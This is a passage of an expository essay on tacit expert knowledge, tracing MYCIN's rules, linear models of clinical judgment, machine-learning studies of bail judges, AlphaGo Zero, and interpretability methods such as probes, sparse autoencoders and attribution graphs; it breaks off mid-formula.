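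1. Start with a goal, such as identifying the organism.
2. Find the rules whose conclusions bear on that goal.
3. Make each condition in those rules a new goal and return to step 2.
4. If no rule bears on a goal, ask the doctor.

For example, the program needed the organism's shape to apply Rule 27. If no other rule could supply the shape, the program prompted the doctor for it.

Several rules often supported the same conclusion. If one rule gave it a certainty of x and another gave it y, MYCIN combined them as follows:

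x + y(1 − x)

Suppose the two values are 0.6 and 0.5. The 0.6 leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the other rule closes half of that gap, so the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total cannot exceed 1. But the calculation treats the rules as separate pieces of evidence. If both rely on the same symptom under different names, 0.8 is too high.

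The result isn't quite a probability, either, because the number in a rule about causes also reflects how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing a treatment. A specialist might therefore give a rare but deadly infection a higher number than its frequency alone would justify. William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, describes this double meaning in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of an article he published in 1983.

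### Asking MYCIN "why" and "how"

MYCIN's makers wanted it to explain itself. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue that experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions, and that it need not imitate human thinking.

In one consultation that Clancey reproduces, the doctor was asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weak defences against infection. Instead of answering, the doctor typed WHY. The program printed the rule it was applying, which said that a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The doctor typed WHY again and got the rule that needed this result, which said that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. A third WHY brought up Rule 543, which treats steroids as evidence that certain bacteria, such as *E.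 coli* (certainty factor 0.4), are causing a patient's meningitis.

The doctor then answered no. In the session afterwards, the user asked how the program knew that the patient had not received steroids. The program cited the rule linking steroids to immunosuppression and referred back to question 23.

These explanations were faithful, because the rules on the screen were the ones that had produced the conclusion. They were also useful, because a doctor who read the chain could see that answering no would rule out steroids, and could change her answer if she hadn't been thinking about steroids. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no such record of their own judgments to consult. However, the explanations described how the program reached its conclusion, which was not necessarily how the specialists whose knowledge it used would have reached it. A specialist might have recognised the same infection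 at a glance and worked out the rule only when an interviewer asked for one.

### Rules without their reasons

MYCIN solved problems well enough that Clancey tried to teach medical students with its rules, using a second program called GUIDON. He was surprised by how little the explanations helped students. MYCIN could interpret WHY only as a request to know which rule needed the information. It could not explain why the rule was correct.

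Clancey's best-known example is a rule about an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth, but MYCIN did not record this reason. In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalls writing an essay in April 1975 that asked why the rule was so difficult to understand.

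So MYCIN could give a complete causal explanation of its advice without being able to justify it. This matters most when a rule should have an exception. If a child might die and no other drug will work, a doctor who knows that young children shouldn't take tetracycline because it stains their teeth can weigh that harm against the child's life, while a doctor who knows only the rule can't tell whether the harm from breaking it would be minor or fatal.

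Specialists didn't always know the missing reasons, so better interviews wouldn't always have uncovered them. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't. When they did offer reasons, they spoke so slowly and tentatively that Clancey doubted they were describing steps they had consciously taken. Unlike Polanyi's cyclist, who follows a rule she can't state, these physicians could state the rule but didn't know what supported it. A pharmacology textbook may be a better source for that justification than a physician's memory.

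The rules also concealed decisions about what to ask first. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, which was just the order in which someone had entered them, so it checked for alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. But a rule's author sometimes had a good reason for putting one condition before another, such as establishing that a patient has meningitis before asking whether bacteria are the cause. A student couldn't tell from MYCIN's rules which orderings were deliberate and which were arbitrary.

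Clancey proposed recording the missing knowledge separately. For Rule 543, the record would include the fact that steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body cause an infection. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues thought of such a record as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993, he was calling it a post hoc "design rationale", which doesn't prove the rule correct but helps later readers see why someone wrote it and how to improve it.

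### Why gathering rules became the bottleneck

AI researchers built many other "expert systems" modeled on MYCIN and found that obtaining the rules was much harder than running them. They called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. It is consistent with Hubert Dreyfus's doubt that experts follow rules at all.

Experts asked for general rules often give textbook ones. The teaching notes in MIT's *Rule-Based Systems and The Focus on Knowledge* advise interviewers to work from specific cases, look into unexplained variations, and treat failures as highly informative. The nurses who sensed infections in premature babies likewise described the cues they used when researchers asked about particular babies. This method works but is slow, because an interviewer has to learn enough medicine to notice that two similar patients received different drugs, then ask why, write a rule, run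 the program, and return with the cases it got wrong.

The rules also affect one another. An expert may give a new rule a certainty of 0.5, but if an existing rule already supports the same conclusion at 0.6, the program will report 0.8, which the expert may think far too high. Somebody then has to adjust the numbers, and an expert who has never thought of his hunches as numbers has little to guide him. The same problem recurs with the next hundred rules, when there are more combinations to check. Most of the finished rules are useless in another field, so the interviews have to start again there.

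None of this proves that experts know things that can't be written as rules. The interviews produced a program that gave good advice. But this method finds a gap only if an expert notices it or an interviewer comes across it by chance, so it can leave many gaps, and nobody can count the ones that remain.

### Fitting a formula to the expert's decisions

A researcher can model an expert's judgment from his decisions alone, without asking him to explain them. The expert rates many cases using the same set of cues, such as test scores. The researcher then uses a computer to fit a weighted sum of the cues to his ratings, much as Morris and colleagues did with people's choices of homes. Psychologists call the result a linear model of the judge.

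Whether the expert or the model predicts better depends on a formula called the lens model equation. The name comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who compared cues to a lens through which people judge something they can't observe directly. In the form given by Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, the equation is:

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

Every term except the square roots is a correlation:

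- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the environment: how closely the best linear formula can match the truth using the cues.
- Rₛ is the predictability of the judge: how closely the best linear formula can match the judgments using the same cues.
- G is the matching between these two formulas, the correlation between their predictions.
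- C is the correlation between what the two formulas miss. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from his formula in the direction of the truth.

The square roots measure how much each formula misses, so any valid knowledge that the linear model fails to capture will show up in the term containing C.

The accuracy of the model of the judge is much simpler:

rₘ = G Rₑ

Rₛ drops out because the model applies the judge's weights the same way every time, and C drops out because the model omits all the judge's departures from the formula, good or bad.

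Suppose the environment and the judge both have a predictability of 0.8, the matching is 0.9, and the judge has no valid knowledge outside the formula, so C is 0. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The model is a crude copy of the judge, but it is considerably more accurate because it leaves out the errors he makes when he is tired, distracted or influenced by the previous case.

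The judge could still beat the model if he has knowledge that it leaves out. With the same figures, both square roots are 0.6, so this knowledge adds 0.36 × C to his score. He needs to make up 0.144, so he beats the model only if C is above 0.4. His departures from the formula would therefore have to follow the truth fairly closely.

### Goldberg's psychologists

Goldberg tested this on personality-test profiles, each with 11 scores, that Paul Meehl had collected from 861 psychiatric patients. The patients' hospitals and clinics had clearly diagnosed them as either psychotic or neurotic. Psychologists traditionally believed that the pattern of the scores mattered, so adding them up would be a very poor substitute for reading the whole profile. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists rate every profile from least to most psychotic, and Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings.

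| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best linear formula for these patients | 0.46 |
| Simple formula using five of the scores | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

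The models beat the psychologists they copied in 25 of 29 cases. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still won in 72% of cases, down from 86%. Most of the differences were small, and the hospitals' diagnoses may have contained errors. Still, no psychologist was much better than his or her own model across the full set of patients.

The terms of the equation show why. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The psychologist lost about 0.07 of accuracy by not following the linear model consistently, and regained about 0.05 through departures from it that were right more often than chance. So the psychologists had some valid knowledge that the linear model missed, but it added slightly less accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

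Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings was a better way to keep that knowledge. It removed much of the inconsistency, since one psychologist's lapses rarely coincided with everyone else's. The average did better than the typical model of a single psychologist, and slightly better than a model of the average itself. Goldberg points out that the method is expensive, because every psychologist has to judge every patient.

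### What a good formula reveals about the expert

Few people disputed that such models predicted clinicians' judgments well. Goldberg thought, however, that researchers had been somewhat wrong to use them to explain clinicians' unspoken method of combining cues.

An experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which Goldberg describes, shows that a model can predict well without explaining correctly. People learned to rate objects by their size, shape and colour. The experimenters made the correct ratings depend on combinations of these features, so no linear formula could be the true rule. One participant's ratings reached a correlation of 0.84 with the correct answers, while a linear model of that participant's ratings reached 0.89. The model did better than the participant even though it certainly misrepresented the rule and probably misrepresented how the participant applied it.

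In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes called a linear model "proper" if its weights were those that best fitted the known outcomes, and "improper" if someone chose them in another way, such as copying a judge or making them all equal. On Goldberg's problem, even formulas with random weights did about as well as the typical model of a psychologist, as long as each weight had the right sign. Equal weights did slightly better. The simple formula in the table above also uses equal weights, adding three of the scores and subtracting two.

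This happens because the cues overlap. If several scores all tend to rise with psychosis, a formula that relies too much on one of them will still rank most patients in roughly the right order. A model's success is therefore weak evidence for its particular weights. A formula might predict nearly all of a psychologist's judgments and still be wrong that the psychologist gave one score twice as much weight as another.

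The formulas still need experts to say which cues to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the score. Dawes gives the example of the Denver police, who had to choose a new bullet. Ballistics experts rated the candidate bullets for stopping power, the injuries they would cause and the danger to bystanders. The city decided how much each concern should count, which is not a question about ballistics, and weighted the three equally.

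### Statistical prediction against clinical judgment

Goldberg's models copied people's judgments, but a formula can also be fitted to outcomes alone. Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed the available studies comparing such formulas with professionals' judgments. In one kind of study, the task was to use graduate students' test scores, grades and letters of recommendation to predict how faculty would rate them. The book alarmed clinicians because the formula did at least as well as they did in every study but one, and a later check of the statistics showed that the exception was a tie. The clinicians always had the information that went into the formula, and in several studies they had more.

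Later reviews supported him. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and professionals in 6% to 16%, depending on how the team analysed the data, with little difference in the rest. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similarly modest advantage for formulas in 2006. The claim that formulas beat experts is therefore accurate only as a summary of the average.

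Meehl also described the kind of case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but we know he has just broken his leg. No formula based on his past habits would include this, and anyone can see that he will stay home. But people too often think they have found a fact this decisive. If they overruled the formula only when they really had, they would beat it more often than they do.

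These comparisons measure how much an expert's unspoken knowledge adds to prediction, but they don't show what that knowledge is. A formula trained only on outcomes might predict better than a doctor by using cues she has never noticed, and then we couldn't learn anything about her judgment from its weights.

### Naming what moves judges

Interviews and linear models both need someone to list the cues in advance. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, looked for cues that nobody had thought to list. They studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant will await trial in jail or at home. By law, judges must base this decision on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again.

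The researchers trained one algorithm on records such as the charge and previous convictions, and a neural network on the police photographs. Given one jailed and one released defendant chosen at random, the combined system gave the jailed one the higher score 78% of the time. With the photograph alone, the figure was 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Depending on the measure, the face accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of what the system could predict. But the whole system explained only 11% of the variation in judges' decisions, so the face explained only a small part of that variation.

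The photographs still made a large difference. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest photograph scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was 4.8 points. Age, gender, race, skin colour and traits psychologists had already studied, such as attractiveness, explained little more than a fifth of the network's predictions.

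At this stage, Ludwig and Mullainathan had only replaced one opaque judge with another. A common technique is to highlight the parts of an image that most affect the prediction, but it was little help. When they tried it on a network that estimated age, it highlighted almost the entire face. They used this procedure instead:

1. Generate a realistic artificial face and alter it gradually so that the predicted chance of jail rises, changing as little else as possible.
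2. Show people pairs of these faces, ask which one the algorithm rates as more likely to go to jail, and tell them whether they are right.
3. Ask them to describe the difference in words.
4. Have other people rate real photographs for the feature they describe, and check whether the ratings match the algorithm's predictions.

People began at little better than chance but reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them said the difference was how well-groomed the defendant looked. The researchers then repeated the procedure with grooming held roughly constant, and about 22% of the comments mentioned a fuller or heavier face. Judges released more of the defendants who looked well-groomed, and more of those with heavy faces. The doctor's colleague explained her alarm in a similar way, using films that differed in one respect at a time, but here a computer chose the difference and strangers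 had to name it.

The researchers do not claim to have proved that these features influence judges. In a separate experiment, volunteers acting as judges were more likely to jail people whose photographs had been altered to make them look thinner-faced or less well groomed, which shows that such features can affect a decision. But the volunteers weren't real judges, who also hear lawyers and see how defendants behave in court.

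If the features do influence judges, they explain the decisions but don't justify them. The face would have had to predict new arrests almost twice as strongly as it did among released defendants to justify the weight judges appeared to give it. Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude only tentatively that the judges were making a mistake, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, and the police may also respond to faces when they decide whom to arrest.

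Most of what the network had learned remained unnamed. The two new features explained about 6% of the variation in its predictions, and together with all the known features they explained 27%. Some of the rest is probably error, but not all of it, because the network's score still helped to predict which defendants went to jail after the researchers controlled for every feature they had named.

Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. None of them named these features, or any aspect of appearance other than race. Yet when the same people looked at pairs of photographs and guessed who had gone to jail, they were about as accurate as the network. Combining their guesses with its scores predicted the decisions about twice as well as either did alone. There were only 360 guesses, but the results suggest that these staff had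 picked up on something in the faces that the network had missed and that they couldn't fully describe.

The researchers could continue the procedure, removing each named feature and looking for the next. They don't know how many rounds would work. Each round needs people who can see the difference and have a word for it, so the procedure can't produce a concept that nobody has yet.

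## How neural networks acquire judgment without stated rules

Ludwig and Mullainathan's network learned to predict judges' decisions from photographs, although nobody had told it to look at grooming or heavy faces. MYCIN's makers could not have built such a program, because they needed somebody to state each rule first. In 2014, the economist David Autor named this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox". People do many tasks by tacit understanding, so nobody can write the instructions a computer would need. Autor expected this to protect many jobs that depend on judgment and common sense. A neural network avoids this obstacle because its programmers write a procedure for learning the task instead of one for doing it.

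### A rule that nobody wrote

Suppose a toy program uses only two cues to predict which patients will get worse: whether the patient is breathing fast and whether the bed is by the window. Each cue has a weight that starts at 0, and the prediction is the sum of the weights of the cues that are present. After each patient, the program subtracts its prediction from the outcome (1 for getting worse, 0 for staying well) and adds half the difference to the weight of each cue that was present.

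1. A patient who is breathing fast by the window gets worse. The program predicted 0, which was too low by 1, so both weights rise to 0.5.
2. A patient who is breathing normally by the window stays well. The program predicted 0.5, so the window's weight falls to 0.25.
3. A patient who is breathing fast away from the window gets worse. The program predicted 0.5 again, so the weight for breathing rises to 0.75.

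After a second round with the same three patients, the weights are 0.875 for breathing and 0.125 for the window. Further rounds bring them closer to 1 and 0. Nobody typed in the rule "worry about fast breathing and ignore the window", but the program now follows it.

A rule encoded in two weights is easy to read. A large network has far more weights, and layers of "hidden" units between the input and the output. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, points out that nobody specifies what values these units should take, even during training. They come to respond to whatever patterns help the prediction, whether or not people have a word for them.

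Training finds what predicted the outcome in the examples, which may not be what matters. If the toy program had seen only the first patient and a healthy one away from the window, both weights would have stayed at 0.5, and being by the window would still have raised its prediction that a patient would get worse. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes a real network that classified pictures of horses correctly by relying on a watermark that all the horse pictures in its training set contained. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the tests didn't reveal the problem.

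The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks AI research now relies too much on learning. In a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, he agreed that it had been fruitless to insist on stated rules for tasks such as recognising faces. But he complained that researchers now make machines learn from data even when people already have good rules, a trend he called "Polanyi's revenge". One team had a program learn to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples instead of giving it the puzzle's simple rules.

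He also mentions a commercially approved melanoma detector that was easily misled by surgical ink marks next to harmless moles. His remedy is less convincing here, because although any dermatologist could have said that ink isn't a symptom, probably none would have thought to until the system made the mistake. MYCIN's interviewers had the same difficulty with gaps in its rules.

### Smolensky's two processors

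Smolensky thought that a theory of the mind needs both stated rules and something like a trained network. He called the part of the mind that carries out instructions step by step the *conscious rule interpreter*. Societies put knowledge into the form of rules, as in laws and the equations of physics, because many people can then access it and check each other's conclusions, and beginners can use it. The *intuitive processor* handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and nearly all other skilled performance. As a person becomes skilled, the intuitive processor takes over from the rule interpreter.

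Many cognitive scientists assumed that the intuitive processor also follows rules, but unconsciously, using much the same concepts as conscious rules. On that view, an expert unconsciously applies the rules that a novice follows deliberately. Smolensky rejected this and proposed that a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, each of which takes part in many such patterns. One early network, which turned English verbs into the past tense, represented the word "go" as a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which people don't think about when they say "went".

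Smolensky concluded that ordinary concepts can't in general describe the intuitive processor completely, formally and precisely all at once. This claim is weaker than saying that nobody can explain an intuition. He thought a precise description was possible at the level of the units, and that ordinary concepts could still provide a partial, informal or approximate one. Most explanations people give each other are all three. He also said that he was setting out a hypothesis rather than arguing for it, and that the "hunch" behind it would take at least a decade to assess.

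### AlphaGo Zero's glance and its search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero has two parts that roughly match Smolensky's. The program plays Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. One part is a neural network that evaluates a position in a single pass, and the other is a search through possible continuations. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported that the program had reached superhuman strength without training on any human games. The researchers did give it some explicit knowledge, including the rules of Go, a way of scoring finished games, and the fact that rotating the board changes nothing.

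When the network receives a position, it outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search then runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each one works like this:

1. Starting from the current position, repeatedly choose the move with the highest score, until this leads to a position the search hasn't examined.
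2. Have the network judge that position.
3. Go back along the path and update the record of each move on it.

The score of a move *a* is:

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

- Q(a) is the average forecast for the positions that the search has reached through this move. It is 0 if the search hasn't tried the move.
- P(a) is the probability that the network gave the move at a glance.
- N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total for all moves in that position.
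- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The second half of the formula favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, but it shrinks for each move as the search tries that move more often. Suppose there are only two moves, c is 1, and the network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. The search has tried A four times, with an average forecast of 0.05, and has never tried B. A scores 0.05 + 0.8 × 2/5 = 0.37 and B scores 0 + 0.2 × 2/1 = 0.40, so the search tries B next. If B leads to a forecast of 0.5, its score rises to about 0.72, and the search will keep returning to it unless later forecasts are worse.

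At the end, the program plays the move that the search tried most often. (Early in each training game, it chooses at random in proportion to the number of tries, so that the games vary.) Training then changes the network so that it gives the search's answer straight away. If the search tried A 300 times and B 1,300 times, the network's new targets are about 0.19 for A and 0.81 for B, almost the reverse of its first impression. Apart from a small penalty for large weights, the quantity that training reduces is:

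(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a)

v is the network's forecast, z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if they lost, and π(a) is the share of the search's tries that went to move a. The first part is large when the forecast was wrong, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's shares. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better targets, and so on.

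Silver and colleagues started their Go program with random weights. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They then trained a larger version for 40 days and compared it with earlier programs, allowing five seconds per move. They also included the larger version's network without search in the comparison, where it played the move to which it assigned the highest probability.

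| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

A player with a 200-point lead on this scale should win about three games in four. The network alone was therefore only slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. But search added 2,130 points to the network's rating, so the network alone would almost never beat the full program.

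AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself rather than by copying experts. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. After three days of training, this network was better at predicting professionals' moves (54% against 49%), but AlphaGo Zero had become the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero also came to prefer some corner sequences that professionals hadn't known. Training can therefore give a machine knowledge that no person had, even tacitly.

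### One move, two ways of reaching it

Suppose that AlphaGo Zero's network and its search choose the same move, the network in a single pass and the search after comparing hundreds of continuations. The same facts about the board make the move good in both cases. Similarly, a child can add up seven eights to get 56, while an adult remembers the answer. "Intuitive" may therefore describe how someone arrives at a judgment, rather than a kind of judgment that reasoning could never reach.

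The two routes overlap, because every simulation relies on the network to judge the position it reaches, unless the game ends there. The search is therefore deliberation made up of quick, intuitive judgments, much as one would expect from the regress argument. It proceeds in successive steps and leaves a record that a person can inspect. But it is not a conscious rule interpreter in Smolensky's sense, since it contains no stated strategy for Go and nothing suggests that it is conscious.

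A critic can object that the network only approximates the search, and the 2,130 points support this. In many positions, the network alone must be choosing moves that the search would have rejected. If an engineer explained one of the network's moves by running the search afterwards, the explanation would be post hoc. It might justify the move, but it wouldn't faithfully describe how the network chose it. If the search preferred another move, the explanation wouldn't even justify the network's choice.

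Some skills also seem to suit step-by-step reasoning better than intuition. Beginners at Go soon learn about "ladders", in which one player chases another's stones in a zigzag that may cross the whole board. To the researchers' surprise, AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in its training. This is probably because a ladder is easy to follow one forced move at a time but hard to judge at a glance, since the result can depend on a single stone in the far corner.

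Later work on chess suggests that the gap between glance and search can be much less damaging. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Stockfish, a chess program that relies on search, to evaluate positions from 10 million human games. They trained a network on the evaluations and had it play on the website Lichess without any search. Against people in blitz games, where each player has only a few minutes, it reached a rating of 2,895, which they described as grandmaster level. They also found that it didn't fully match Stockfish. (The network's many layers might do some looking ahead of their own, so "without search" means only that no separate program does it.)

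The objection therefore limits the claim without defeating it. A trained response can match deliberation in most ordinary cases and still fail in the rare ones where the steps matter most. Nobody can tell from a quick answer whether the case is one of the rare ones.

### Davies's test for tacit knowledge

A network can play as if it knew a principle of Go without containing anything that corresponds to the principle. Fodor's account of shoe-tying faced the same problem. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test that requires more than behaviour that fits a rule, but doesn't require the rule to be written down inside the system. Budding applies this test to language models.

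On Davies's account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single cause inside it is responsible for all the cases that the rule covers. Budding illustrates this with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It answers "Paris" to both "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of". The network might have memorised each sentence separately, or a single mechanism might produce the answer whenever a sentence is about the Eiffel Tower. The answers would be the same either way, but the network would have tacit knowledge of where the tower is only if it used the single mechanism.

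This definition makes tacit knowledge easier to test for than the usual one does. If a researcher alters the common cause, all the answers about the Eiffel Tower should change together, whereas in the network that memorised its answers, altering the cause of one should leave the others unchanged. The philosopher W. V. Quine had asked how anyone could tell which of several rules guides a speaker when all of them fit what the speaker says. Davies answers that we can look for the cause inside the speaker.

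He set three conditions:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something, as words do.
- *Causal systematicity*: cases that belong together in meaning share a common cause inside the system.
- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs for those cases share some physical property that sets the common cause to work.

Davies thought the type of network Smolensky described failed the third condition. Its pattern for "coffee" changes with context, so the pattern in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If no single property is present every time the network processes "coffee", there may be no common cause for a rule to describe.

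### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding argues that Davies asked for too much in requiring sentences about the same thing to share an identical property. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding thinks it is enough for the sentences' lists to be so close together that the model handles them in the same way. This is a reasonable change, but closeness can't guarantee the same handling, because a network can respond quite differently to two nearly identical inputs. Budding admits that it is hard to confirm directly that the model processes such sentences through the same pathways.

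Her main evidence is an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They first looked for the part of a language model that mattered most when it completed a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. They found that certain middle layers were important, then changed the weights in one of them so that the model would answer "Rome".

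The edit targeted only one sentence, but it also changed the model's answers to paraphrases. After another edit, which moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Its answers about unrelated things mostly stayed the same. Budding concludes that the edited layer works as a kind of common cause, and that there is preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

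She acknowledges the weaknesses. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and others changed unrelated answers, perhaps because the same units take part in many processes. The model, GPT-J, was an early one. The most serious problem is that Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023 and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places the tracing had identified. The tracing may therefore not show where the common cause is, or the model may spread the fact over several layers.

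A simpler reading of Hase's result, which Budding doesn't rule out, is that the edit may have created a common cause for the answers instead of revealing one that was already there. Suppose a model uses separate mechanisms to answer ten paraphrases of a question about the Eiffel Tower. An edit that changes "Paris" to "Rome" just before the output would still change all ten answers together. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the unedited model used the same mechanism for all the paraphrases, for example by disabling that mechanism and checking that every one of those answers fails while its other answers survive.

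Even if Budding is right about the Eiffel Tower, AlphaGo Zero's preference for a new corner sequence is a harder case, because anyone can state where the Eiffel Tower is. Researchers have extracted some concepts from its successor AlphaZero, but Davies's test doesn't require that a common cause can be described in words. Budding allows that some causes inside a network might be impossible to describe in words even in principle, and that others might need technical terms that most people lack. She says that whether researchers can find and describe the causes in a given network is a question for experiments.

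## What researchers have recovered from inside neural networks

An engineer can read every number inside a neural network as it runs, and can change one and run the same case again. Nobody can do either with a chess master's brain. Researchers have used this access to recover some of the knowledge stored in networks, occasionally in a form people can learn.

### Probes

Researchers call the numbers that a layer's units produce the layer's activations. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read a known concept from them. To build one for "the king is in danger", a researcher records the activations for many chess positions, labels each position, and fits a weight to every unit so that this sum is high when the king is in danger and low when it isn't:

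w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is one unit's activation and each w is its weight. The researcher then tests the formula on new positions.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's training included no human games and did not reward playing like a person, so it apparently learned some of the same concepts independently.

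A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already named. It also shows only that information about a concept is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations that seem to represent it and see whether the output changes as predicted.

### Sparse autoencoders

Looking at single units is a poor way to find concepts that nobody has named, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Like Smolensky, many researchers think a network represents a concept as a pattern of activity across many units, which they call a direction. This would let a network store more concepts than it has units, as long as only a few are active at once.

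A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for these directions. It turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. In the standard version, training reduces this quantity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

- x is the list of activations.
- fᵢ is the strength of feature i, which can't be negative. Each feature has its own direction, with a fixed length of 1.
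- x̂ is the rebuilt list. The autoencoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant.
- ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.
- λ sets how heavily training penalises the total strength of the features.

Suppose a layer has two units, both with an activation of 3. The autoencoder could use one feature for each unit, with a total strength of 6, or a single feature that points equally along both units, with a strength of about 4.2. Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the single feature incurs a smaller penalty, so training favours it. Training also pushes the strength slightly below 4.2, because a small reduction lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. This version of the method therefore has some built-in reconstruction error, which newer designs reduce.

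Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in one of its Claude models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it enough, the model produced statements that it was the bridge, which is good evidence that they had named the feature correctly.

The features still leave out a good deal. In the same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The list of features also depends partly on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights, and in one case the resulting lists shared only about 30% of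 their features. Each list is therefore one useful way to divide up the network's activity, and there may be others.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show which of them caused which. An attribution graph tries to trace this for a single answer:

1. Replace parts of the network with a substitute made of sparse features, and add a correction for whatever the substitute gets wrong on this input.
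2. For each pair of connected features, multiply the strength of the earlier one by the weight of the connection. This estimates how much it contributed to the later one.
3. Remove the features and connections that made little difference to the answer.
4. Change a feature in the original network and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a collection of these graphs in 2025. One traces how Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for "Dallas" and "state" activated a feature for "Texas", which together with "capital" led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore identified the state as an intermediate step, instead of simply associating Dallas with Austin.

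Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs do not explain anything that passes through the corrections in step 1. They also do not explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, which may be the most important part of how it reached an answer.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that people didn't have. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They then compared the plan AlphaZero chose with plans it had considered and rejected, and looked for a direction v that separated them:

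minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

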